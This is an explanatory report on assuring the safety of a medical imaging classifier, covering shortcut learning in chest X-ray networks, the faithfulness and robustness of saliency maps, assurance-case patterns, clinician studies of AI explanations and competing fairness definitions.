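Zech and colleagues scored their networks by AUC, the chance that a random chest X-ray with pneumonia ranks above a random one without it. Ranking the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same hospitals but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

They also trained a network to identify which hospital a film came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai films. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. These heatmaps came from the network that identified hospitals, but people often retell the result as a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital markers, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) does.

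The better evidence against the pneumonia detector comes from an experiment that varied the pneumonia rate at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the detector scored 0.739 on films from the training hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on films from the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

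Zech and colleagues mention another shortcut, this one for detecting collapsed lungs. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is visible on the X-ray. A network that has learned to detect the tube could miss a collapsed lung in an emergency patient who does not have a tube yet.

### Plausible maps and faithful maps

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation could be called "right" in either sense. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

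Suppose the X-ray network has learned the chest-tube shortcut and marks a treated patient's scan as urgent. One explanation method produces a map that highlights the collapsed lung. Any radiologist would accept this map, so the scan counts towards I. Another method highlights the tube, which the network actually used. The radiologist disagrees with this map, so the scan counts against I, even though only this map would reveal that the network may miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient.

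Suppose the network relies on the tube in 1 urgent scan out of 5 and on the lung in the rest. A faithful method can score at most 0.8. A method that highlights whatever looks most like disease, regardless of what the network relied on, could score close to 1. A vendor who has to reach 0.9 can retrain the network or switch to the second method, and switching is much cheaper.

On its own, the measure captures plausibility, weighted by how often each kind of scan occurs. It is more informative if the hospital first shows by other means that its maps are faithful. A low score would then mean that the network often relies on something a radiologist would not. That is worth investigating even if the network has found a real sign that radiologists overlook.

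Even a faithful map shows only where the network found its evidence, not what the evidence was. When Zech and colleagues divided the films into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify an NIH film with at least 95 percent certainty. A map centred on the lungs could therefore come from a network that is using the lungs to identify the hospital. Some cues are also invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work by the paper's own team in which Alzheimer's classifiers exploited patients' sex and race in brain scans, even where nobody could see the cues.

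A map can also lead a checker to blame a sound network. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to judge bone age from hand X-rays. For some networks, they added a hospital tag to every training X-ray of a child before puberty. They then scored how closely the maps for tagged X-rays matched a map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where unrelated images score near 0. Maps from four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag, and still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for networks that ignored it.

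The tag was visible, and the checker knew to look for it. When Adebayo and colleagues instead used a blurred background as the shortcut, none of the attribution methods revealed it reliably. In a blinded study, no type of explanation led participants to reject the faulty models conclusively.

### How often maps and radiologists agree

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) come closest to measuring I for chest X-rays. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on NIH films and tested both on films from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 findings from Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined 57.5 percent of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1 percent for the vision transformer. Other radiologists, asked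 to mark the most representative point, chose a point inside that area 88.8 percent of the time.

If one radiologist's mark misses another's outline in 11 percent of cases, a human expert would not meet a requirement that the interpretability probability I be at least 0.99. This limits how high a hospital can set the requirement.

Like the pfd, the score I also depends on the mix of diseases among the patients. Across all the findings that radiologists had marked, the convolutional network's rate was 48.7 percent at NIH, 54.1 percent at Stanford and 32.7 percent in Hanoi. It located an enlarged heart 96 percent of the time at NIH but thickening of the lung's lining only 5 percent of the time in Hanoi.

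Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a sensible-looking map makes a decision more trustworthy, using a cruder score: the degree to which a map concentrates on the chest rather than the rest of the picture. In Hanoi, 56.6 percent of the convolutional network's positive findings were wrong. Keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps cut this to 50.3 percent, while keeping the half with the network's highest confidence scores cut it to 42.1 percent. At NIH, choosing by the maps slightly raised the share of wrong findings, from 63.6 to 64.8 percent.

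For that network, plausible maps were associated with correct findings at one site and with incorrect findings at the other. A warning system tuned at NIH therefore did worse in Hanoi with the map score than without it. The score is crude, since a map that highlights the wrong lung still passes, and a closer comparison with radiologists' outlines might work better. But even when a network wrongly reports a disease, its output usually depends on the chest area of the image, so it is not surprising that so many mistakes come with plausible maps.

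### Who marks the scans

The measure meets the first of the Bayesian calculation's four conditions, a yes or no for each scan, once somebody has fixed the cut-off. It meets the third, inputs from ordinary use, as long as nobody is trying to manipulate the maps. It only partly meets the fourth, because the value of I depends on the network, the explanation method and the radiologists together. LIME can also give different maps for the same scan on successive runs.

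The second condition, that someone can observe the event, is the hardest to meet. A disagreement about explanations can be observed only if a radiologist writes down an explanation to compare with the map, which is not part of anyone's normal work. The radiologist should also write it before seeing the map, since the map might influence it.

The hospital could pay for an audit. About 10 of its 200 daily scans are urgent, so if radiologists outlined every urgent scan, the hospital would have 1,000 comparisons after 100 days. If the map agreed with the radiologists in 575 of them, the estimate would be 57.5 percent, give or take about 3 points.

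Conservative Bayesian inference adds little to that, because it is meant for rare failures and disagreements are common. A network with I = 0.575 would have a 0.4 percent chance of no disagreements in even ten urgent scans. The extension proposal is workable for this measure, but an ordinary survey would be enough, and it would mainly require radiologists' time.

### Where the prior would come from

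The audit supplies only the data for the update. The proposal bases the prior on verifying that explanations stay stable when the input changes slightly.

In *SAFARI*, Huang and colleagues measured that stability as a probability instead of a verified share of the input space. Take one image, change its pixels at random by amounts too small for a person to notice, and find the proportion of the changed copies that give a misleading result. There are two kinds of misleading result:

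- The label stays the same but the map changes. They count a map as changed if its correlation with the original falls below 0.4.
- The label changes but the map stays the same, with a correlation above 0.6. This could reassure a radiologist about a new and wrong answer.

Many of these events are too rare to count directly. In one set of tests on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, about 1 copy in 209,000 kept its label but had a different map. Simple random sampling would need about 11 million copies to estimate that rate to within roughly 14 percent.

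They used subset simulation, which reliability engineers developed for rare failures. It starts with a batch of random copies and keeps the 10% whose maps changed most. It then takes small random steps from these to produce a new batch, discards any copy whose map changed less than the previous cut-off, and again keeps the top 10%. Each round reaches events about ten times rarer, so five rounds reach those with a probability of about 1 in 100,000.

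With this method, 15,000 samples gave the same precision as the 11 million. The saving in computing time is probably smaller than it looks, because the standard setting used 250 small steps to produce each new sample, and every step needs a new map. That comes to nearly 4 million maps by the paper's formula for computing time. The saving is much larger for rarer events. In one case, subset simulation needed 80,000 samples, while simple sampling would have needed about 5 × 10³¹.

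Huang and colleagues then compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network is trained on images altered to make it fail. The table gives natural logarithms of the probabilities, averaged over 100 images, so more negative numbers mean rarer events. The estimates go no lower than −100. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of objects and animals, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces.

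| Images | Training | Map changes, label kept | Label changes | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | −3.87 | −24.28 | 99.1% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | −28.67 | −84.15 | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | −18.63 | −31.55 | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | −100 | −92.57 | 70.3% |
| CelebA | Ordinary | −21.58 | −13.77 | 91.7% |
| CelebA | Adversarial | −100 | −95.09 | 78.9% |

On MNIST with ordinary training, the maps were far more fragile than the labels, at about 1 copy in 48 (−3.87) for the map and 1 in 35 billion (−24.28) for the label. On CelebA the labels were more fragile, at about 1 in a million, compared with 1 in 2.4 billion for the map. An assessor therefore cannot infer the stability of the explanations from that of the labels. The second kind of misleading result, a new label with the old map, was even rarer, at −31.47 on MNIST and −70.82 on CelebA.

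Adversarial training made both labels and maps much more stable. It barely reduced accuracy on digits but reduced it substantially on the other two datasets. Penalising sharp bends in the network's response instead brought map changes on CelebA down to the same −100 and kept accuracy at 90.4 percent.

These average logarithms can be misleading in a safety case, because an assessor needs the average probability, which can depend almost entirely on a few fragile images. If 99 images each had a probability of 1 in 35 billion and the hundredth had 1 in 2, the average logarithm would still be about −24, but the average probability would be 1 in 200.

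Even when explanations rarely fail at random, someone who looks for failures can find them. Huang and colleagues searched for the worst small change to each image. For the ordinary networks, they found changed images that kept their label but whose explanation maps had an average correlation below 0.1 with the original maps.

### A stable explanation can be wrong

Suppose a tool proves that maps are stable across 90 percent of the input space. This supports a claim that I is at least 0.9 only if the map at the centre of each stable region agrees with a radiologist's explanation. If radiologists agree with 60 percent of those central maps, and the regions are equally likely to occur, the proof supports only 0.54. Someone has to check the central maps, just as Dong and colleagues had to check that a robust label was also correct.

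A map that doesn't depend on the network at all would be perfectly stable, and some maps may come close. *RoentMod* (2025), a project that edits chest X-rays to expose shortcuts, cites studies in which maps stayed nearly identical after researchers replaced the network's learned numbers with random ones. Such maps probably trace edges in the picture. Not every method fails this way, since Chapagai and colleagues found that their Grad-CAM maps changed almost completely when they randomised the final part of each network.

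If a small alteration to the scan makes the network rely on the chest tube instead of the lung without changing its predicted label, a faithful map should change to show this. *SAFARI* would count that change as a misinterpretation, and a method that smoothed it out would score better.

The explanation method can also be unstable by itself. On MNIST, LIME and SHAP maps changed in roughly 63 to 73 percent of the altered copies. When Huang and colleagues stopped LIME from redrawing its segments for each copy, the logarithm of this proportion fell from −0.37 to −34.22. They attribute fragile explanations to the network's geometry rather than the method, but this result suggests that, at least for LIME on digits, most of the fragility came from how the method divided the image into segments.

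### Testing faithfulness directly

Most tests of faithfulness remove the parts of an image that a map marks as important and record how the network's output changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, warns that researchers measure faithfulness with several tests that are not equivalent. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted label's probability when the important parts are removed, and a larger drop indicates a more faithful map. Sufficiency is the drop when only those parts remain, so a smaller drop is better.

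In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that these two tests, and a third called infidelity, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose an X-ray shows both a rim of air and a chest tube, either of which would make the network label it "urgent", and the network gives that label a probability of 0.95.

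| What the map marks | Probability with only that part left | Probability with that part removed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole tube | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Half the tube and half the rim | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The first map scores higher on sufficiency because the tube alone nearly preserves the output, while the second scores higher on comprehensiveness because removing its parts weakens both signs at once. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither test is simply mistaken. Each specifies what the general idea of faithfulness leaves open: which altered inputs to try, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. A hospital that reports a faithfulness score should therefore justify its choice of test by what the map is for. For example, it should test sufficiency if it wants to learn whether the tube alone can trigger an urgent label.

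A more practical weakness of removal tests is that their results depend on the object's size. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite images, points out that removing a few pixels barely affects the output when the object fills most of the image, but can affect it sharply when the object is small. The same maps would probably look more faithful for a small nodule than for an enlarged heart.

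An image with parts missing is also unlike the training data, so the network may process it differently. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) therefore compares the network's internal activity on the altered image with its activity on the original. If the network gives the same label but computes it differently, the test has not confirmed the explanation of the original decision.

The method in Alkhatib and Lowry's *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) comes closer to what a safety case needs. It finds image regions that are enough to preserve the network's prediction whatever the rest of the image contains, with a reliability the user chooses. It is calibrated on sample images without human explanations, so a hospital could apply it to every scan without a radiologist's outline. A map of the chest tube would also pass if the tube were enough to produce the urgent label,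 so someone would still have to look at the map and recognise the problem.

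## Interpretability as an argument about people and context

A map that exposes the chest-tube shortcut is useful only if somebody looks at it, understands it and still has time to act. The interpretability probability I includes none of these conditions, so a hospital could score well on it even if only the vendor's engineers ever opened the maps.

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, treat interpretability as a claim that must be argued for. Their argument pattern is a GSN diagram whose top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Each project fills in the model, the kind of interpretability it needs and the context.

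### Method, context and format

A project first has to decide why it needs interpretability. Ward gives two contrasting cases in *Interpretability requirements*. One project may have to explain accidents after they happen, for legal reasons. Another may be unable to tolerate an accident, so it needs a model whose future behaviour people can predict.

The purpose determines what kind of interpretability to ask for. Ward and Habli call a model transparent if people can understand how it really works, for example if they can take the inputs and work out the same outputs in a reasonable time. They call a model explainable if a later analysis can show why it decides as it does. That analysis may cover the whole model, by approximating it with a simpler one, or a single decision, as a heatmap does.

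The pattern then splits the top claim into three:

- The method is right, meaning that it provides the kind of interpretability the project asked for and is faithful enough to the model.
- The context is right, meaning that explanations reach the right audience, at the right time and in the right setting.
- The format is right, meaning that this audience can understand the explanations and finds them relevant.

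The claim about time reveals a serious problem with the X-ray network. Suppose the hospital wants heatmaps so that radiologists can catch urgent scans in the routine queue. A radiologist sees the heatmap only on opening the scan, and a routine scan may not be opened until three days after the patient's lung collapsed. Even a heatmap that was faithful, clear and in perfect agreement with the radiologist would come too late. To catch the dangerous failure, the hospital would need someone to look at routine scans on the day they arrive.

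The claim about method is harder to support. Ward and Habli list three weaknesses of post hoc explanations, even those from methods that aim for high fidelity. These explanations do not capture causes, several very different ones can fit the model equally well, and a small change to the input can alter them a lot. The pattern therefore requires evidence that explanations are faithful as well as that users are satisfied.

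The pattern does not set a standard for either. Its claims contain words such as "sufficiently" and "suitably", and each project decides what they mean. A hospital can use the pattern to discover that it forgot to ask who reads the maps, but not to decide whether a map that is faithful 80 percent of the time is good enough.

### A retinal system that clinicians can partly read

Ward and Habli try the pattern on a DeepMind system that reads eye scans with two neural networks. The first network turns the scan into a map of the tissues. The second uses this map to produce a diagnosis and a referral, with confidence levels. Nobody has interpreted either network, but a clinician can read the map that passes between them.

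| Claim | Support that Ward and Habli give | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Right kind of interpretability | The system's steps resemble those of a clinician | Clinicians can predict the system's referrals from its maps |
| Faithful | The map is a real stage of the computation | Engineers alter parts of the map and record which changes affect the referral |
| Right time and setting | The map appears in the clinic with each diagnosis | Observers see clinicians open the map before they decide |
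| Right audience and format | Retinal clinicians already understand such maps | Clinicians catch more wrong referrals with the map than without it |

The case for faithfulness is the strongest of these. A heatmap estimates what mattered to a network, whereas the tissue map is the second network's input. A clinician who compares the map with the scan can see whether the first network has mislabelled something. This follows from the system's design and needs no experiment.

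Ward and Habli go further and argue that the method is faithful by definition, because the interpretation of the system's logic is that logic itself. This is true of the order of the steps, but not of how the second network gets from the map to a referral, which could depend on a quirk in the tissue's shape that no clinician would consider. A clinician might look at the same map, reach the same diagnosis for a different reason, and wrongly conclude that the system reasons like a clinician.

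The claims about people rest mostly on assertion. Ward and Habli treat it as clear that clinicians need access to the explanations in the clinic, and they presume that the system would have been just as accurate without the map. They report no test of whether the map helps clinicians understand the system better, and they leave testing the pattern with practitioners to future work.

The same design could help with the X-ray network. A first network would mark air, tubes and scars on the film, and a second would choose the queue from those marks alone. Engineers could then erase the tubes from the marks and see whether the queue changed. They could also leave tubes out of the marks, so that the second network never received them. The first network might still learn to mark air wherever it detected a tube, but a radiologist could check the mark and see that there was no air there.

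### Explanations as evidence before release

An explanation can enter a safety case as evidence for another claim, such as that the network relies on signs of disease. Engineers gather this evidence before release and may spend weeks on it. Once they find and remove a shortcut, the patient is safer even if no radiologist ever sees an explanation. An explanation can also be a safety measure during use, when a radiologist relies on it to notice that an output is wrong. The hospital then has to show that busy staff catch errors with it.

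*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) concentrates on evidence gathered before release. Its example is a network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while leaving it in too long prolongs the patient's risk of pneumonia.

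Jia and colleagues' first use of explanations in their safety argument concerns the training data. Some patients in the records had needed the breathing tube put back within 48 hours, perhaps because doctors had removed it too early. The researchers trained one network with these patients and one without them, then picked a test patient on whom the two networks disagreed. The network trained without those patients correctly predicted that the test patient should stay on the ventilator.

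To find out which training cases had misled the other network, they used influence functions. These estimate how the error on one test case would change if one training case counted slightly more:

influence(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training case and L is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The slope ∇L(z) measures how the loss on the training case changes as the network's internal numbers change. H measures how the loss curves, and its inverse converts that slope into an estimate of how the training case moved those numbers. The slope ∇L(z_test) converts this movement into a change in the test patient's error. A positive result means the training case made the prediction worse. The calculation avoids retraining the network once for every training case.

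Three of the 15 most harmful training cases were patients who had needed the tube again, and Jia and colleagues left all such patients out of the final training set. The result suggests a plausible cause for one error. It is weaker evidence that the final network is safer, since it comes from a single patient, chosen because the networks' recommendations differed. Comparing how often each network recommended removing the tube too early would test this more directly.

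Their second use is to check that the network relies on sensible factors. They scored each input's importance and averaged the scores over the dataset. The highest-scoring inputs were the patient's level of sedation, the oxygen content of the air supplied, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures, which matched the clinical literature and clinicians' opinions. Age, sex and ethnicity scored near zero. This is reassuring about the typical patient, but an average can hide an input that matters a great deal for a few patients.

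The third use concerns robustness. They generated three counterfactuals, which are altered versions of one patient's record that reverse the prediction. The one with the fewest changes altered five of the 25 inputs, and they take this as a sign of robustness for that patient. A verification tool would try to prove that no smaller change exists, but a search that finds none does not prove this. They acknowledge that one patient is too few and mark the robustness goal as needing further development.

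Jia and colleagues see no role for explanations in showing that the software is correctly built and gives repeatable results, because ordinary software engineering already has methods for that. They also point out that an explanation only describes what a model does, so a clinician has to judge whether the model should do it. They conclude that explanations are valuable evidence but cannot assure safety by themselves, and that a system like theirs would often need clinical trials as well.

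Explanations are better at revealing a fault than at ruling one out. If a map leads engineers to a shortcut, they can confirm it by removing the cue and running the network again. But the network may still use a shortcut nobody thought to look for even when the maps look fine, such as the blurred backgrounds in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues.

### What regulators and operators need to know

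In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) make a related distinction based on who receives the explanation. Their white paper comes from engineers in aviation, rail and car manufacturing, where an authority must often certify a system before anyone may use it. A precise and correct explanation would let that authority assess the design properly. But they warn that it may not be possible to produce one for a learned model, and that methods for proving an explanation correct are still lacking.

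An operator needs explanations to control the system, and how much they need to know depends on how far the system acts alone:

- A fully autonomous system has no operator. Explanations can help investigators find the cause of a failure and work out which other situations it affects.
- Some systems can hand control to a person. That person needs to know what is happening, why the system has handed over and what they can do about it. The model's internal logic is unnecessary, and studying it could waste time they do not have.
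- Other systems work under supervision, and the operator overrides decisions they disagree with. Delseny and colleagues give medical diagnosis as an example, and argue that the doctor must understand why the model chose one diagnosis out of all the possible ones.

By these definitions, the X-ray network belongs in two categories. It works under supervision in the urgent queue, where a radiologist reviews each scan within the hour. In the routine queue it is autonomous for several days, so the hospital needs strong evidence about the network's behaviour before release and a way to investigate failures afterwards.

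### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Suppose the network misroutes a fraction x of scans and a reviewer catches a fraction c of those mistakes in time. The fraction of scans that are misrouted and not caught in time is then x(1 − c). An explanation works as a safety measure if it raises c. Experiments report overall accuracy more often than c, and overall accuracy can improve while c stays the same or falls.

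A randomised trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023 tested explanations of a biased model. In it, 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged the causes of acute respiratory failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. Each saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps as explanations of the predictions.

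Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heatmaps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heatmaps. With the biased model, the 95 percent confidence interval for the heatmaps' effect runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial does not show whether, or how much, they helped.

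*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which argues for moving away from explanations, quotes the 9.1-point fall in accuracy among clinicians who saw heatmaps but omits the larger fall among those who did not. Readers could wrongly conclude that the heatmaps caused the fall. More worryingly, the heatmaps exposed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, and the clinicians' accuracy still did not recover, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

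In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 113 radiologists to look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, with either an AI score alone or a score and a heatmap. The heatmap raised balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on X-rays with and without lesions, from 79.1 to 83.8 percent.

All of that gain came from healthy patients. Radiologists identified 90.4 percent of the films with lesions with or without heatmaps, so the experiment offers no evidence that heatmaps reduce missed lesions. Those who saw heatmaps accepted the AI's correct outputs more often (82.1 percent of the time, against 72.4 percent), and so raised fewer false alarms. They also overruled its wrong outputs slightly less often, but this is weak evidence of harm because the reported accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong on only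 five films.

Senoner and colleagues also tested 48 factory workers who inspected circuit boards, and the heatmaps did help them reject wrong outputs. One likely reason is that a missing component is obvious once a worker looks in the right place, while a faint lesion is hard to judge even when a radiologist looks straight at it.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested written explanations by giving 101 radiologists 20 difficult cases with CT or MRI images. One group worked alone. The others received output from GPT-4, an older language model, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

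The radiologists who received step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who received only a diagnosis. But asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also raised its accuracy from 75 to 80 percent. Radiologists who received the reasoning still did better in an analysis that adjusted for this. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant, though this also removed the cases where the format made the most difference.

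The table shows how often people overruled wrong outputs in these two studies. The figures from Spitzer and colleagues cover cases where both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong.

| Participants and explanation | Overruled with explanation | Overruled without |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, heatmap (Senoner and colleagues) | 96.9% | 86.4% |
| Radiologists, heatmap (Senoner and colleagues) | 50.8% | 57.7% |
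| Radiologists, step-by-step reasoning (Spitzer and colleagues) | 69.6% | 69.4% |
| Radiologists, list of five diagnoses (Spitzer and colleagues) | 20.0% | 69.4% |

In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about equally often whether or not they saw the reasoning behind them. These overruling rates do not support the paper's conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians spot errors. The list of five diagnoses appears to have made the radiologists much more likely to accept a wrong one. Each format had only four to seven wrong answers, and not always on the same cases, so some of the difference may come from the cases.

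Wider reviews also find mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, reports that explanations improved performance in 5 of 13 studies, had no effect in 6 and did harm in 2. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps and similar methods tended to improve clinicians' opinion of the AI, but their effects on clinicians' decisions were less clear. Explanations based on similar examples or medical concepts looked more promising, but Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile.

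Part of the variation may come from whether people can check the explanation. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, people who read chest X-rays with explanations they could check against the film looked back and forth between the AI's output and the film more often when the AI was wrong. They were also less likely to accept its advice without checking. They rejected more wrong advice, but that result is only background in the study.

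The type of explanation also affects which errors people can find. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* studied radiologists who used AI to work out how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation let them verify individual lesions but gave them no way to check how the AI had combined the lesions into a stage. This supports Ward and Habli's demand that a project team first decide what people need to understand.

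The effect of an explanation also depends on who reads it. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) reports an experiment with 4,302 people in which explanations helped members of the public classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. Yet *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a skin-disease experiment in which explanations made lay people more inclined to defer to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its wrong advice. A hospital should therefore test explanations on the staff who will use them.

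Training staff to be sceptical may not be enough. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a study in which lessons in AI literacy did not eliminate automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. It also cites experiments with second-opinion systems in which people more often made the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. An explanation that only makes people more trusting would reduce the second problem but worsen the first.

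Participants in all these experiments also saw AI errors far more often than reviewers in the hospital would. Half of the AI predictions in the JAMA trial came from the biased model, and the AI that Senoner and colleagues used was wrong on 1 film in 10. If the X-ray network just meets its target, a reviewer would see one dangerous error in 1,000 scans. People may well be less alert to errors they see so rarely, so hospital reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of them than the participants did.

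### The case for transparent models

If explanations of opaque models are so unreliable, a hospital might do better to use a model that doesn't need them. Jia and colleagues report that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation computed after the fact "must be wrong", because if it matched the original model completely, people could use the explanation and discard the model. Some researchers conclude that safety-critical work should use only models that people can understand directly, such as short decision trees or formulas with a few weights.

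The argument shows that such an explanation must leave something out or get something wrong somewhere, but the explanation can still be right about the decision in front of the radiologist. A heatmap that correctly identifies the chest tube as the reason for one urgent label is useful, even though nobody could reconstruct the network from it. However, it is difficult to know which heatmaps are correct.

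*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* argues instead that human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and that people rely on those reasons anyway. This is a fair point about everyday practice, but patients also rely on a doctor's training, record and ability to answer further questions. With a heatmap, they can rely only on whatever record the hospital has collected for it.

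The same article cites the experiment by Senoner and colleagues as evidence that heatmaps help people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. For radiologists, the experiment only partly supports this, because they accepted more correct outputs but did not reject more incorrect ones.

Transparent models may also be less accurate. Jia and colleagues recommend the transparent model when its performance is similar, but on their ventilator data it performed worse. Their neural network reached an AUC, the ranking score that Zech and colleagues also used, of 0.923, against 0.827 for logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. But opaque models were not always more accurate, since a simpler neural network scored 0.784, below logistic regression.

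A formula with a separate weight for every pixel of an X-ray would be simple in form, but no radiologist could make sense of it. Jia and colleagues note that even supposedly interpretable models become hard to follow when they have too many inputs. A design with a readable intermediate stage, like the retinal system, is a more realistic compromise.

The hospital could also focus on catching wrong outputs without explaining them, for example by withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians making treatment decisions about acute respiratory failure. Withholding the inaccurate predictions undid much of the harm they caused, but clinicians then more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. This happened mainly among clinicians with no experience of AI, who may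 have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. If an X-ray network withholds its prediction for a scan, it should therefore send the scan to the urgent queue.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends verifying outputs directly. At the hospital, a radiologist could read a random 19 of the roughly 190 routine scans on the day they arrive. This would catch about one in ten misrouted scans, whatever the cause, as long as the radiologist recognised the mistake. The hospital could also use the results to estimate how many misrouted scans it was missing.

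## Fairness: how errors and correct outputs fall on different groups

Zhao and colleagues define a fair network as one whose predictions are unbiased with respect to protected features such as race or gender. People who share such a feature form a protected group, and the law often restricts treating them worse than others. The definition leaves the meaning of "unbiased" open. Researchers have proposed several precise versions, and a network usually cannot satisfy them all at once.

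### Four definitions

Suppose 10 percent of scans from the hospital's older patients are urgent, but only 4 percent of those from younger patients are. Statisticians call these figures base rates.

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires the network to send the same share of each group to the urgent queue. With these base rates, the hospital could do that only by sending healthy younger patients to the urgent queue or by making sick older ones wait. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers parity suited to hiring or admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but finds it hard to justify for scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It is just as hard to justify for triaging patients who may have a collapsed lung.

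An equal-error-rate requirement compares groups only among patients with the same true condition. The network must miss the same share of urgent scans in each group and raise false alarms on the same share of routine ones. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls this equalized odds. As the paper points out, a predictor that matches every label always satisfies it, but that is an advantage only if the labels are correct.

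Calibration within groups means that the probabilities the network reports are accurate for each group. Of the older patients' scans given a 0.3 probability of being urgent, 30 percent should turn out to be urgent, and the same should hold for younger patients. Otherwise, a radiologist who saw 0.3 would have good reason to treat an older patient differently from a younger one.

Individual fairness ignores groups altogether. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), it means that people who are similar for the purpose of the task should get similar results. Someone defines a distance d(x, y) between any two patients, and the network's outputs for them may differ by no more than that distance:

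|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

This rules out abuses that demographic parity allows, such as a hospital sending the required number of older patients to the urgent queue but picking them at random. Choosing the distance is difficult. Two films with the same thin rim of air look alike, but the air may be more dangerous to a patient of 80 with weak lungs than to one of 25. Somebody has to decide whether that makes the two patients dissimilar.

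### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a score American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. The score's developer replied that defendants rated high risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. Chouldechova shows that both claims were correct. In the data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, and when base rates differ that much, a score that meets the developer's criterion must have unequal error rates.

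Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for calibrated probabilities. Instead of error rates, they use average scores. Urgent patients should get the same average score, a, in both groups, and routine patients should get the same average score, b. Let μ be a group's base rate. If the scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of urgent patients in it, so

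μa + (1 − μ)b = μ, which gives b = (1 − a) × μ/(1 − μ)

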